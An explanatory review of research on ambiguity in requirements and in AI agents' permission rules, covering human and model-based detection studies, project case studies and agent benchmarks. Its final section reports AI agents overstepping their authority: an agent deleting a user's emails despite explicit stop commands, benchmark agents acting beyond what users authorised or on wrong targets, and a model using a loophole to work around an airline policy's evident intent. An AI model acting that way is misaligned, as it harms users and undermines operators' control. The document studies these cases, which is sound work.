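Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, counted the ambiguities that reviewers found, without assuming a correct total. They gave 17 graduate students 104 lines of a US regulation on electronic health records, along with definitions and examples of six types of ambiguity. In 50 minutes the students found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, about one for every three lines.

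That figure includes vagueness and incompleteness, which Massey and colleagues count as types of ambiguity. These were the two most common types, averaging 9.8 and 9.0 per student. Without them, the average is about 15 ambiguities per student, which is still a lot for 104 lines.

The students often disagreed about what they had found. Massey and colleagues measured agreement on scales where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The students scored 0.32 on the number of ambiguities of each type, but only 0.04 on whether a given paragraph was unambiguous. All of them considered one of the 23 paragraphs ambiguous, and all but one said the same of another, but they agreed little about the other 21.

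The low agreement has two possible explanations. Each student may have found a different part of a large set of real ambiguities, in which case more reviewers would find more of them. Or the students may have disagreed about what counts as ambiguous, in which case a longer combined list would contain many items that most readers would dismiss.

There is some evidence that reviewers differ both in what they notice and in what they choose to mark. One paragraph required systems to log users off after "a predetermined time of inactivity". One student noticed that "time" could mean a time of day, so that the system would have to log people off at closing time. Massey and colleagues had missed this despite studying the text many times. The students' interests also affected what they marked. Those more interested in policy or business reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as those more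 interested in technology, while the technology group reported 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as the policy or business group. It seems unlikely that the two groups differed this much only in what they were able to see.

A larger experiment, on one narrow kind of ambiguity, found even less agreement. *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories* (Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues, 2019) studied near-synonyms, which are different terms that may refer to the same thing. For example, one requirement for a website mentions a "media gallery" and another a "gallery". Similarly, an agent's policy might forbid sharing "client records" in one clause and permit sharing "customer data" in another, and the agent would have to work out whether these are the same.

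Dalpiaz and colleagues divided 57 master's students into 28 groups and collected 28 sets of real requirements. Four groups examined each set. Two had no time limit and typically took two to three hours. The other two had 30 minutes, one with pen and paper and one with a tool that coloured terms by how likely they were to be near-synonyms. The groups tagged more than 1,000 ambiguities, but all four groups working on the same set agreed on only two of them.

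The researchers compared the 30-minute sessions with a reference list that the students had compiled for each set. They measured precision, the share of flagged items that were ambiguous, and recall, the share of ambiguous items that were flagged. Sessions with pen and paper had an average precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.37, against 0.51 and 0.25 with the tool. The difference in precision could be due to chance, but the difference in recall was statistically significant.

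The test was not entirely fair to the tool, because every group had practised tagging by hand on two other sets. Some students also reported that the colours made them concentrate on individual words and overlook the context. The recall figures may be too high for both methods, because most of the students' reports described the reference list as incomplete. Even so, the result is more convincing because Dalpiaz and colleagues built the tool themselves and expected it to do better.

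### Which ambiguities cause harm

Finding every ambiguity would matter less if most were harmless. Massey and colleagues cite Chantree, Nuseibeh and others (2006), who called an ambiguity "innocuous" if only one reading is reasonable, so people are unlikely to misunderstand it. They called it "nocuous", or harmful, if several readings are reasonable and people may choose different ones. Massey and colleagues didn't try to separate the two kinds because the students in their study lacked the legal knowledge to tell which readings were reasonable.

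Their results suggest that the students considered many of the ambiguities tolerable. When students judged that engineers should be able to build software that complied with a paragraph, they had still marked an unintentional ambiguity in it 48% of the time, compared with 89% for paragraphs they judged engineers could not implement. Kamsties and colleagues also report that people translating a document into a specification language interpreted 72% of its ambiguities correctly, so an ambiguity that reviewers miss doesn't always lead to a mistake.

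A panel can measure harmful ambiguity directly by how often pairs of its members disagree about what a clause means. If nine of ten people choose one reading and one chooses the other, nine of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 20%. If the panel splits five to five, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. An operator could set a limit on disagreement and rewrite any clause that exceeds it. A sensible limit would depend on the action, because 20% disagreement is a nuisance in a rule about the format of a weekly summary but could be serious in a rule about deleting files.

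Researchers have tried to predict such disagreements with software instead of a panel. Chantree and others worked on sentences with "and" and "or", using statistics about how words are distributed in text. For example, if "archived contracts" is a common phrase, "archived" probably applies to both nouns in "archived emails and contracts". Dalpiaz and colleagues report that another group trained a program to predict when readers would disagree about what a pronoun refers to.

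However, disagreement among panel members doesn't reveal every harmful ambiguity. The whole panel can agree on a reading the author didn't intend. A rule that causes no harm among colleagues can also cause harm once an agent applies it. Suppose all ten colleagues think the deletion clause requires approval for deleting, but the program that enforces it requires approval only for archiving. The panel will report no problem, and the agent will still delete files without asking. The panel has to include, or at least represent, every person and system that will interpret the rule.

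### Word lists and parsers

For several decades, most automated tools searched requirements for suspicious words and grammatical patterns. NASA developed one of the earliest, ARM, in the 1990s. *Using NLP tools to detect ambiguities in system requirements* (Bajceta, Leon and colleagues, 2022) tested three other tools and a reconstruction of ARM on 180 requirements for a train propulsion system made by Alstom. An experienced Alstom engineer had separately marked 74 of the requirements as ambiguous, and the researchers treated the engineer's judgment as correct.

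| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| QuARS | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| RETA | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| RCM | 0.68 | 0.38 |

RETA had very high recall, but it flagged almost every requirement, partly because it treats plurals and passive sentences as warning signs. Since 74 of the 180 requirements were ambiguous, flagging all 180 would give a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 1. RCM had the highest precision, but Alstom developed it, so its word list may suit the way Alstom's engineers write.

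The comparison also depends on one engineer's opinion. The student reviewers agreed little with each other, so a second engineer might have marked quite different requirements and changed all the scores.

Some of these tools would work poorly on an agent's permissions. ARM, QuARS and RCM all flag "may" and "can", because in a requirement for a train these words leave the builder unsure whether to include a feature. A permission needs a word like "may", so the tools would flag nearly every permission. RETA would probably flag the deletion clause for the plural "files", the pronoun "them" and the word "or", but a reviewer would still have to find the two readings.

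Parsers can list both readings, but they also list many that no person would consider. Kamsties and colleagues note that some tools avoid this by choosing a default reading. The user then gets no warning that other readings exist, just as when a careless reader picks one without noticing the others.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can use context in ways that a word list can't, so it might be able to separate real ambiguities from merely suspicious words. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this with Orchid, a collection of 1,304 small programming tasks. They had a language model rewrite each task's description in four ways, adding a lexical, syntactic or semantic ambiguity or making it vague. People spent more than 246 hours checking 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten descriptions.

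Yang and colleagues use an exact definition of ambiguity, which works for rules as well as programs. A description $R$ is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, $I$ and $I'$, that give different results for some input $x$:

$$\exists I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R)\; \exists x:\; F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(R)$ is the set of plausible interpretations and $F_I(x)$ is the correct output for input $x$ under interpretation $I$. One task asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, or remove both copies and return 1, 3. An agent that cleans up duplicate files would face the same choice, and a mistake would matter more. For a rule about an agent, $x$ would be a trace and $F_I(x)$ a verdict on it, so a rule is ambiguous if one plausible interpretation permits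 some trace that another forbids.

The researchers asked five models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-Coder and CodeLlama) whether each original and rewritten description was ambiguous. Precision was close to 50% for most models. Recall varied more, from about 30% for CodeLlama in several tests to 100% for Claude 3.5 in some.

A precision of 50% is worse than it sounds. Each rewritten description has one original, so if the researchers compared equal numbers of each, a model that called everything ambiguous would also have scored 50%. With equal numbers, precision $P$ and recall $R$ determine the share of clear descriptions that the model wrongly flagged:

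$$\text{false alarms} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

On one set of syntactic ambiguities, Claude 3.5 had a precision of 49.8%. It flagged 98.1% of the ambiguous descriptions but also about 99% of the clear ones, so its answers gave almost no information about which were ambiguous. The highest precision in any test was 58.5%, for DeepSeek-V3 on vagueness. It flagged 88% of the vague descriptions but also about 63% of the clear ones.

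The models often could not identify the ambiguity even when they correctly said there was one. On the same syntactic set, Claude 3.5 identified the ambiguous words in only 25% of the descriptions. In another 73%, it called the description ambiguous without finding the source. The models did better on some semantic ambiguities, where DeepSeek-V3 offered plausible interpretations or asked a relevant question in about 63% of cases.

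When people wrongly call an ambiguous text clear, it is because they overlook the second reading. These models mostly made the opposite mistake, answering that nearly everything was ambiguous. Some of their false alarms may have been correct, though. Yang and colleagues treated the original descriptions as clear, but they had removed the examples of inputs and outputs before rewriting the descriptions. Some of the originals may have been ambiguous without those examples, and a model would have been marked wrong for saying so.

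All five models are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. The results show that these models detected ambiguity unreliably when asked about it directly, but this is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, look for terms that people with different knowledge would understand differently. For example, an administrator might take "real-time" monitoring to mean an update every minute, while an engineer might expect one every few milliseconds.

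The system first has a language model write a question about each potentially confusing term. It then searches the rest of the requirements document for answers. If it finds answers to all the questions, it labels the requirement clear. Otherwise, it searches three collections of Wikipedia articles that stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one document, the novice's collection had 99 articles and the expert's had 31,774. If the passages it retrieves from the three collections are not similar enough to each other, it labels the requirement ambiguous.

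Nair and Anish tested the system on two US documents about road transport, using four small models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). GPT-4o-mini did best overall, with a macro-averaged recall of about 0.75. Macro-averaging normally means calculating recall separately for the ambiguous and the clear requirements and taking the mean, so the share of ambiguous requirements it caught could be higher or lower than three-quarters. By that measure, flagging every requirement would score 0.5. The final test included only about 30 ambiguous requirements.

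Two transport experts had labelled the requirements and agreed very well, scoring 0.89 on a scale like the one Massey and colleagues used. But GPT-4 had written novice, intermediate and expert interpretations for them to consult. Nair and Anish acknowledge that these interpretations may have influenced the experts' judgments, which might partly explain why the experts agreed so much more than the students had.

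The system also suggests clearer wording, which is risky when the reviewer doesn't know the project. One requirement was that a road data system calculate "measures of effectiveness". The suggested version changed these to measures of daylight with exact brightness thresholds, which made the requirement much more precise but unrelated to roads.

### Could a model replace the panel?

A panel of readers is expensive, but a language model can produce a hundred interpretations of a clause in a few minutes. If they vary in the same way as people's, an operator could use them to find harmful ambiguities without a panel.

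The Orchid experiments provide some encouragement. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs for every description and ran them all on the same tests. They counted a pair of programs as conflicting if the results differed on at least one test. This is the same calculation as the share of disagreeing pairs on a panel. These are the average conflict rates for the 164 tasks from one of the two sources that they used:

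| Model | Clear descriptions | Ambiguous descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| All five together | 30.6% | 36.5% |

On one of the two main sets of tasks, every model's programs conflicted more often when the description was ambiguous, so the variation partly reflects ambiguity. But they also conflicted when it was clear, presumably because some programs contained mistakes. CodeLlama had a higher conflict rate on clear descriptions than DeepSeek-V3 had on ambiguous ones, so an operator couldn't use the same limit for both models. Combining the models weakened the contrast between clear and ambiguous descriptions. On the other set, CodeLlama's rate was slightly lower when the descriptions were ambiguous.

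Yang and colleagues suggest that developers treat conflicting programs as a warning sign and clarify the requirement before going further. They didn't test how many ambiguities this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. The method might work better for rules about agents, because the model could judge a short trace without writing a program, which would leave less room for unrelated mistakes.

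Agreement among the answers is harder to interpret. The panel-size formula assumes independent readers, but a hundred answers from one model all come from the same training. If the model tends to produce one reading, the hundred answers will agree, just as the water tank engineers did. Using several models helps only if they tend to produce different readings.

The model also lacks information that a panel can bring. A colleague from the IT department may know that the project folder is on a shared drive, but the model has that information only if someone supplies it. Nair and Anish tried to supply different backgrounds through Wikipedia, with mixed results. Their system missed an ambiguity in a requirement to detect "data submission errors". The model had generated a suitable question about it, but the passages retrieved from all three collections were too vague and similar to reveal the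 ambiguity. Wikipedia is even less likely to cover details specific to one company, such as how its approval button works.

A direct test would be to give the same clauses and traces to people and to a model, then check whether the model's answers vary on the same clauses that people disagree about. Neither of these 2026 papers includes such a comparison. Until an operator has such evidence for their model, it is safer to have the model suggest readings and write traces on which those readings differ, and to have people decide what the agent should do in each trace. This would save the panel much of the work, and a wrong suggestion would take only a little of the readers' time.

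Another reason to sample the model that will run the agent is that its reading will determine what the agent does. If it interprets the deletion clause as requiring approval before deletion in all of a hundred samples, the operator has learned how that model is likely to interpret the clause. But the clause still has two readings, and the next model or the program that checks the trace may use the other one.

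## Does ambiguity in a specification cause projects to fail?

Finding ambiguity takes hours of skilled work, which is worthwhile only if undetected ambiguity does damage. Writers on requirements usually assume that it does. Kamsties and colleagues warn that unnoticed disagreements about a requirement can lead to disastrous software failures. But few researchers have tested this assumption. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) report in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* that only 18% of the publications they had earlier reviewed used empirical evidence to establish how faults in requirements affect later work.

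Three studies have looked for the damage in finished projects, and all three found very little.

### A cancelled system

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, chose a project in which ambiguity was an obvious possible cause of failure. In December 2007, a contractor began building a large data-processing system that was estimated to take 10,000 hours. Eighty people spent more than 40,000 hours on it. An independent team then ran acceptance tests and found over 100 blocking problems. The project was cancelled in May 2009. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of the problems.

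The requirements were ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers took a sample of 102 of the 279 requirements, spread across all categories. Three professionals who knew nothing about the project spent two and a half days writing down what each requirement meant. They compared their answers and had to support any difference with an argument or an example. They disagreed about 66 of the 102, and for 25 of those, each had a different interpretation. Two reviewers using a checklist based on the handbook by Berry and colleagues marked about 82 as ambiguous. A parser found several grammatical structures for 94 requirements and only one for another. It could not parse the other seven.

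### One serious issue in forty

The test team had reported 256 issues, 125 of them blocking or urgent. De Bruijn and Dekkers set aside 16 of the 125 that concerned matters such as incomplete documentation. While reading the other 109, they noticed five that had probably come from ambiguity, because someone had labelled them that way or people had argued about what a requirement meant. They analysed these five and another 35 chosen at random.

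They blamed ambiguity for an issue only if it met four conditions:

1. The software satisfied the requirement.
2. The test team rejected it because of a different reading that was also valid.
3. The test team was not just asking for a different design where the requirement left the design to the contractor.
4. Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

Only one issue met all four.

| Cause | Issues |
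|---|---|
| The contractor admitted that the software was wrong | 27 |
| No requirement covered the matter | 5 |
| The feature existed but the test team did not know about it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 3 |
| The test team wanted a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguity | 1 |

The one requirement that caused trouble was that large processing jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame". Speeding them up took one engineer about three months, or roughly 550 hours, which is about 2% of the project's 30,000-hour overrun. Strictly speaking, "reasonable" is vague rather than ambiguous, so de Bruijn and Dekkers traced none of the 40 issues to a choice between two exact readings.

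Gaps in the requirements seem to have mattered more than ambiguity. De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 admitted errors and found no relevant requirement for nine. The contractor had accepted those nine as bugs because it thought the complaints were reasonable. Adding the five uncovered matters and the request for a new feature brings the total to at least 15 of the 40 issues that concerned something the specification did not require.

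The four conditions are strict, though, and may leave out some of the harm that ambiguity caused. Suppose a programmer misreads an ambiguous requirement, a tester complains, and the programmer concedes the point. That issue fails the first condition and counts as an admitted error, even though the wording caused it. In an actual case, a requirement called for users to be able to control the application by keyboard. The test team reported that users could not, and listed the key controls it had expected. The contractor had built a keyboard interface with different controls. De Bruijn and Dekkers acknowledge that the vague requirement led to a misunderstanding, but they did not blame ambiguity because the requirement was intentionally vague to let the contractor choose a design.

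The issue list also can't show every effect of ambiguity. The project's records don't show how much of the overrun came from unclear requirements, and de Bruijn and Dekkers say they can only speculate about why the project ended. They suspect that schedule pressure led to careless work and that a steady flow of new defects destroyed the customer's confidence.

Ribeiro (2016) objects in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* that a random sample can easily miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. Indeed, if exactly one of the 104 issues outside the suspicious five had been a costly result of ambiguity, a random sample of 35 would have missed it about two times in three.

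### Projects that succeeded

Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, studied a successful project that had 205 requirements and whose developers tested continually. According to Ribeiro's summary, they examined 100 defects and traced three to ambiguity, all cheap to repair. They too sampled the defects at random.

Ribeiro tried to avoid this weakness by searching whole documents for the ambiguities that engineers were most likely to have overlooked. A large company supplied specifications containing 12,054 requirements on 277 pages for three systems it had built for its own use. Ribeiro looked for five kinds of ambiguity that come from everyday habits of speech, such as putting "only" before the verb, using "this" to refer to a whole idea, or writing "if not" after several conditions. People rarely notice these, so Ribeiro expected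 them to survive repeated reviews.

Ribeiro discarded an ambiguity if the engineers had left comments about it or would probably have resolved it from their knowledge of the project. That left 18, an average of one for every 15.38 pages, but 12 of them were in the shortest document, which had 40 pages. The average understates how much ambiguity the engineers had missed, because Ribeiro searched for only some kinds.

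Ribeiro then ranked the ambiguities by how much damage they might do and asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the worst, though there was time for only four of the 18. One was a "this" with five possible meanings, which affected how the software carried out a process. Another affected the maximum size of a data structure. None of the chief engineers had been aware of the ambiguities, and none knew of any damage from them. They reported that everyone on each team had read the sentences the same way.

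This is also unconscious disambiguation, but it turned out better than in the water tank example. The engineers did not need to notice a second reading because they all settled on the intended one.

The evidence for this is rather weak. It consists of the chief engineers' recollections, and an engineer who never noticed an ambiguity might not have connected a later defect with it. The company had also implemented all three systems successfully, so none of them could have been a project that ambiguity ruined.

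Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, nevertheless conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved interpret a specification the same way. That conclusion is too strong for a study of three projects at one company, and Ribeiro acknowledges in the thesis that case studies like these do not generalise. The result is more credible because they were trying to disprove the two earlier studies. Berry had also co-written the 2013 study and the handbook on avoiding ambiguity, and so had little reason to want to find that ambiguity was harmless.

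### Frequent misreadings, rare damage

An experiment by Frattini and colleagues seems to point the other way. They asked 25 people from industry and universities to turn each of four requirements with different faults into a domain model, a diagram of the things a system deals with and how they are related. In one requirement, a data processing unit stored data for scientific evaluation, and "it" had to comply with certain principles of data storage. "It" could mean the unit, the data or the evaluation. Ambiguous pronouns strongly affected the diagrams and often led participants to connect the wrong things. Passive sentences, which requirements guides also warn against, made little difference.

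These results are compatible with the case studies because they concern different stages. Let $m$ be the probability that someone misreads an ambiguous clause, and $c$ the probability that somebody catches the mistake before it does harm. The probability of harm is then

$$m\,(1-c)$$

Frattini and colleagues' experiment is evidence about $m$. It simulated a single step of development, with no test team afterwards to catch mistakes, whereas the case studies looked for harm that remained at the end of a project. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people misread 30% of ambiguous clauses. If colleagues catch 95% of the mistakes, only 1.5% of the clauses do harm, compared with 30% if nobody catches any. A project can therefore contain many misreadings and suffer little damage.

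### What protected the projects

In the cancelled project, the contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. It held 180 hours of workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design. The customer never formally agreed to the design, but the discussions probably settled many questions. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that people ask what a document means when it has a bad reputation, and they worry that one with a good reputation might do more damage because developers would trust it and ask less.

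Shared background helped even when nobody asked what a requirement meant. De Bruijn and Dekkers' panel agreed about some vague computing terms because all three members had worked in computing. Ribeiro's engineers knew how their company did business, and the teams talked throughout each project. People don't notice that they are relying on shared background, so they don't notice when a newcomer lacks it. Ribeiro warns that a replacement might read the same requirement differently.

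The cancelled project also had an independent test team with little contact with the developers. The testers interpreted the original requirements themselves instead of working from the contractor's design, so they had a good chance of exposing any strange interpretation by the developers.

Finally, the developers had time to correct mistakes. The slow processing jobs were found during acceptance testing, and an engineer could spend three months improving them. On the project that Philippo and colleagues studied, continual testing presumably helped to keep repairs easy by finding mistakes early.

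These protections plausibly explain why so little went wrong, but none of the three studies compared similar projects with and without them, and nobody has measured how much each one contributed.

### An agent acting alone

All five projects involved people building software, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference from these studies. An agent could read the deletion clause, decide that only archiving needs approval, and delete three drafts a few seconds later.

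The agent has some of the shared background, because a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has probably learned that people dislike losing files. But it may lack the kind of local knowledge that Ribeiro's engineers had, such as that this team keeps its only signed copies among the drafts.

The operator can still hold workshops and run tests before the agent starts work, but the agent does not attend the workshops. A programmer who does can remember what the customer meant even if nobody updates the document, whereas an agent needs the answer in its instructions. Writing it down takes effort. De Bruijn and Dekkers spent about half a day rewriting five ambiguous requirements, and the average length rose from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on four of the five. Nobody checked whether the new versions expressed what the customer wanted, and removing the ambiguity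 meant prescribing particular solutions where the customer had been willing to leave a choice.

Once the agent is running, there is no second reader of the rule unless someone has built one in. A program or a person that checks each deletion before it happens can do the testers' job if the check relies on a separate reading of the rule. A review of the trace the next morning can find a mistaken deletion only after it has happened.

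The loss of time matters most when an action can't be undone. If the agent wrongly archives three drafts, the operator can fix the clause later, much as the contractor fixed the slow jobs. After a permanent deletion, fixing the clause protects only the files that remain. An agent also works fast enough to apply the same wrong reading to thousands of files before anyone looks.

This evidence does not show that most ambiguous clauses will cause trouble. The case studies are grounds for ignoring ambiguity where mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, but much weaker grounds for ignoring it in a rule that controls payments or deletions.

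The deletion clause also lacks the bad reputation that may have helped the cancelled project, and the operator is unlikely to hold a workshop about it. The agent could make up for much of this by asking the user before deleting anything, but it would first have to recognise that it needed to ask.

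## What do AI agents do when a rule can be read in more than one way?

When an agent deletes something its user wanted to keep, there are at least three possible explanations. The rule may have had two readings, and the agent acted on the one its author didn't intend. The rule may not have mentioned deletion, so the agent had to infer what the user wanted. Or the rule may have clearly prohibited deletion, and the agent broke it or lost track of it. News reports tend not to distinguish these cases because the damage looks the same, but clearer wording fixes only the first. The second requires another clause in the rule, and an agent that loses track of a clear rule would also lose track of a better-worded one.

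### A clear instruction that got lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison reports that her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway, and it kept going after Yue sent it "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything".

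The instruction had only one reasonable reading, so ambiguity did not cause the problem. According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, in which the control program shortens the record to fit the model's limits, and the shortened record no longer contained the instruction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, which supports her explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue had deleted all the ones she found but could not rule out having missed one.

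SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent's later reply that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence that the rule survived compaction, because Yue had just restated the rule in the question.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Emily's request doesn't say whether the agent may act on its suggestions, although most people would infer that she wanted to decide for herself. If she had written "archive or delete old emails after I approve", the request would instead have had the same ambiguity as the deletion clause.

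### What the 19.2% figure measures

SmarterArticles uses Yue's story to introduce Zhang and colleagues' main result, that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The story and the result have less in common than this suggests.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 reported cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The researchers ran every task on GLM 5.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using three control programs and two levels of reasoning effort for each model, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs across the 24 combinations of model, control program and effort. Extra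 reasoning made almost no difference overall: the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

The agents' authority came only from what the user wrote. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, so an agent might be able to delete a file it had no permission to delete. For each task, the researchers listed the actions that would exceed the agent's authority. They did not show the agent this list, and they checked that nothing it could see revealed the boundary. Most of the tasks therefore seem to test whether an agent can work out limits that the user left unstated, whereas Yue had stated the limit.

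Ambiguity can explain only part of the 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues classify their tasks by 14 "triggers", circumstances that might lead an agent to overstep. One is a phrase with two distinct readings, and another is an instruction with a vague scope. The others include expired instructions, conflicting settings and permitted procedures that take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The paper doesn't give a rate for each trigger, so ambiguity's share is unknown. But 118 of the 286 tasks relied on malicious material, such as a forged approval. The remaining 168 were split among the two triggers about unclear wording and ten others.

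The agents were fairly consistent about which tasks they got wrong. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, an agent would have overstepped at least once in three attempts about 47% of the time. Agents actually did so 24.3% of the time. Overstepping on a task probably has a recurring cause, such as the way the agent habitually reads a phrase. An operator who reruns the task and gets the same result therefore learns little about whether the agent understood the request.

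Agents seem to do better when they can look up the limits. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents in business settings where a written policy is available. In runs where the agent gathered enough evidence before acting, the four best configurations decided correctly in 97% to 100% of cases where the action was unauthorised, compared with 55% to 60% for the Doubao-Seed models. These runs were not a random sample, since an agent that checks the policy first may also be more careful in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that the best agents usually respect a limit once they have found it in writing.

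### The airline that allowed upgrades

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report on the model, describes a case of ambiguity in τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer service calls. The policy of the simulated airline prohibited changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers change cabin class and let people with other tickets change their flights. When customers with basic economy tickets asked for a different flight, the model upgraded them to a higher cabin and then changed the flight, with the option of downgrading them afterwards. In one run its reasoning included "This would be within policy!" The test's answer key required a refusal, so it counted these runs as failures.

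The policy has two readings, which differ on when the reservation must be basic economy for the prohibition to apply. Let $B(t)$ mean that the reservation is basic economy at time $t$, $M(t)$ mean that the agent changes the reservation's flights at time $t$, and $t_0$ be the time of booking.

$$\forall t\,\big(M(t) \rightarrow \neg B(t)\big)$$

$$B(t_0) \rightarrow \forall t\,\neg M(t)$$

The first formula prohibits changes while the reservation is basic economy. The second prohibits changes to any reservation booked as basic economy, even if its fare class has since changed. Upgrading before changing the flight satisfies the first formula but violates the second. If both readings are plausible, the policy is ambiguous by Yang and colleagues' definition for Orchid, because one reading permits a trace that the other forbids.

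There is a good case that the model did nothing wrong. The policy expressly allowed each step, and the first reading is the more natural one for a rule about a type of ticket that customers can upgrade. It also makes commercial sense, because airlines sell inflexible tickets cheaply and a customer who pays the difference has arguably bought the flexibility. An airline that wanted upgraded tickets to stay fixed could have said so in the policy. Anthropic took this side in its launch announcement, calling the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in a passage quoted by *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the announcement as adding that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure".

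On the other side, the airline presumably had a reason for the prohibition, which achieves very little if anyone can avoid it in two steps. A customer who upgrades, changes flights and then downgrades even ends up with a basic economy ticket on a different flight, which looks like exactly what the airline meant to rule out. The system card is closer to this view than the announcement was, describing the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". A human employee who discovered the workaround would probably check with a supervisor before offering it to every caller.

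The change seems permitted if the customer pays for the upgrade and keeps it, but much harder to defend if the agent reverses the upgrade afterwards. The model also found another option, which was to cancel the reservation and book a new one. It reasoned that this was not a "modification", so whether the rule allows it depends on what that word covers.

The answer key is not proof of what the airline intended. Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline test that dealt with the loopholes and several other problems, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the original τ-bench airline test reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions.

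The engineers in the water tank example never noticed that they had a choice of readings, but Opus 4.5 had evidently compared the policy's wording with what the customer wanted and looked for a way to provide it that the wording allowed. Anthropic thinks the model did this out of empathy for customers in difficulty. In one run, after a simulated customer mentioned a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. Anthropic advises operators who want to prevent an outcome, and not just one method of reaching it, to word their policies precisely.

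### How often agents ask

An agent that recognises an ambiguity can ask what the rule means. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this, using 48 tasks with complete instructions and six other versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The versions that changed the constraints (the permitted actions, access rules and approvals) are the closest to an unclear permission. In a scheduling task, the version with ambiguous constraints prohibited material that was clearly secret but described tools for reading a profile as resources for the job. The version with missing constraints left out the prohibition.

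Five models ran in four control programs, three times per version, which made 20,160 runs.

| Part of the instructions | Asked a question | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything complete | – | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
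| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The agents asked least often about constraints, where they also went wrong most often. This is probably because an unclear constraint doesn't stop the work. An agent that doesn't know what to produce is stuck until somebody tells it, but an agent that doesn't know which files are off limits can open them all and finish on time. The result in the bottom row is less bad than it looks, because an agent can't be expected to obey a restriction it had no way of knowing about. The 46.6% is more worrying, because those agents were given a restriction, even if it was unclear.

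Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate the value of an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. Compliance with ambiguous constraints rose only from 46.6% to 50.8%. The gain was small because the agents asked too few questions. Of the runs that did contain one, 55% changed from failures to successes under this estimate.

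Agents also guess when they don't know which object a user means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches from a code repository, with instructions of varying clarity. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and within scope when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the target was least clear. Across the five combinations of model and control program, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, and acted on the wrong target or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3%.

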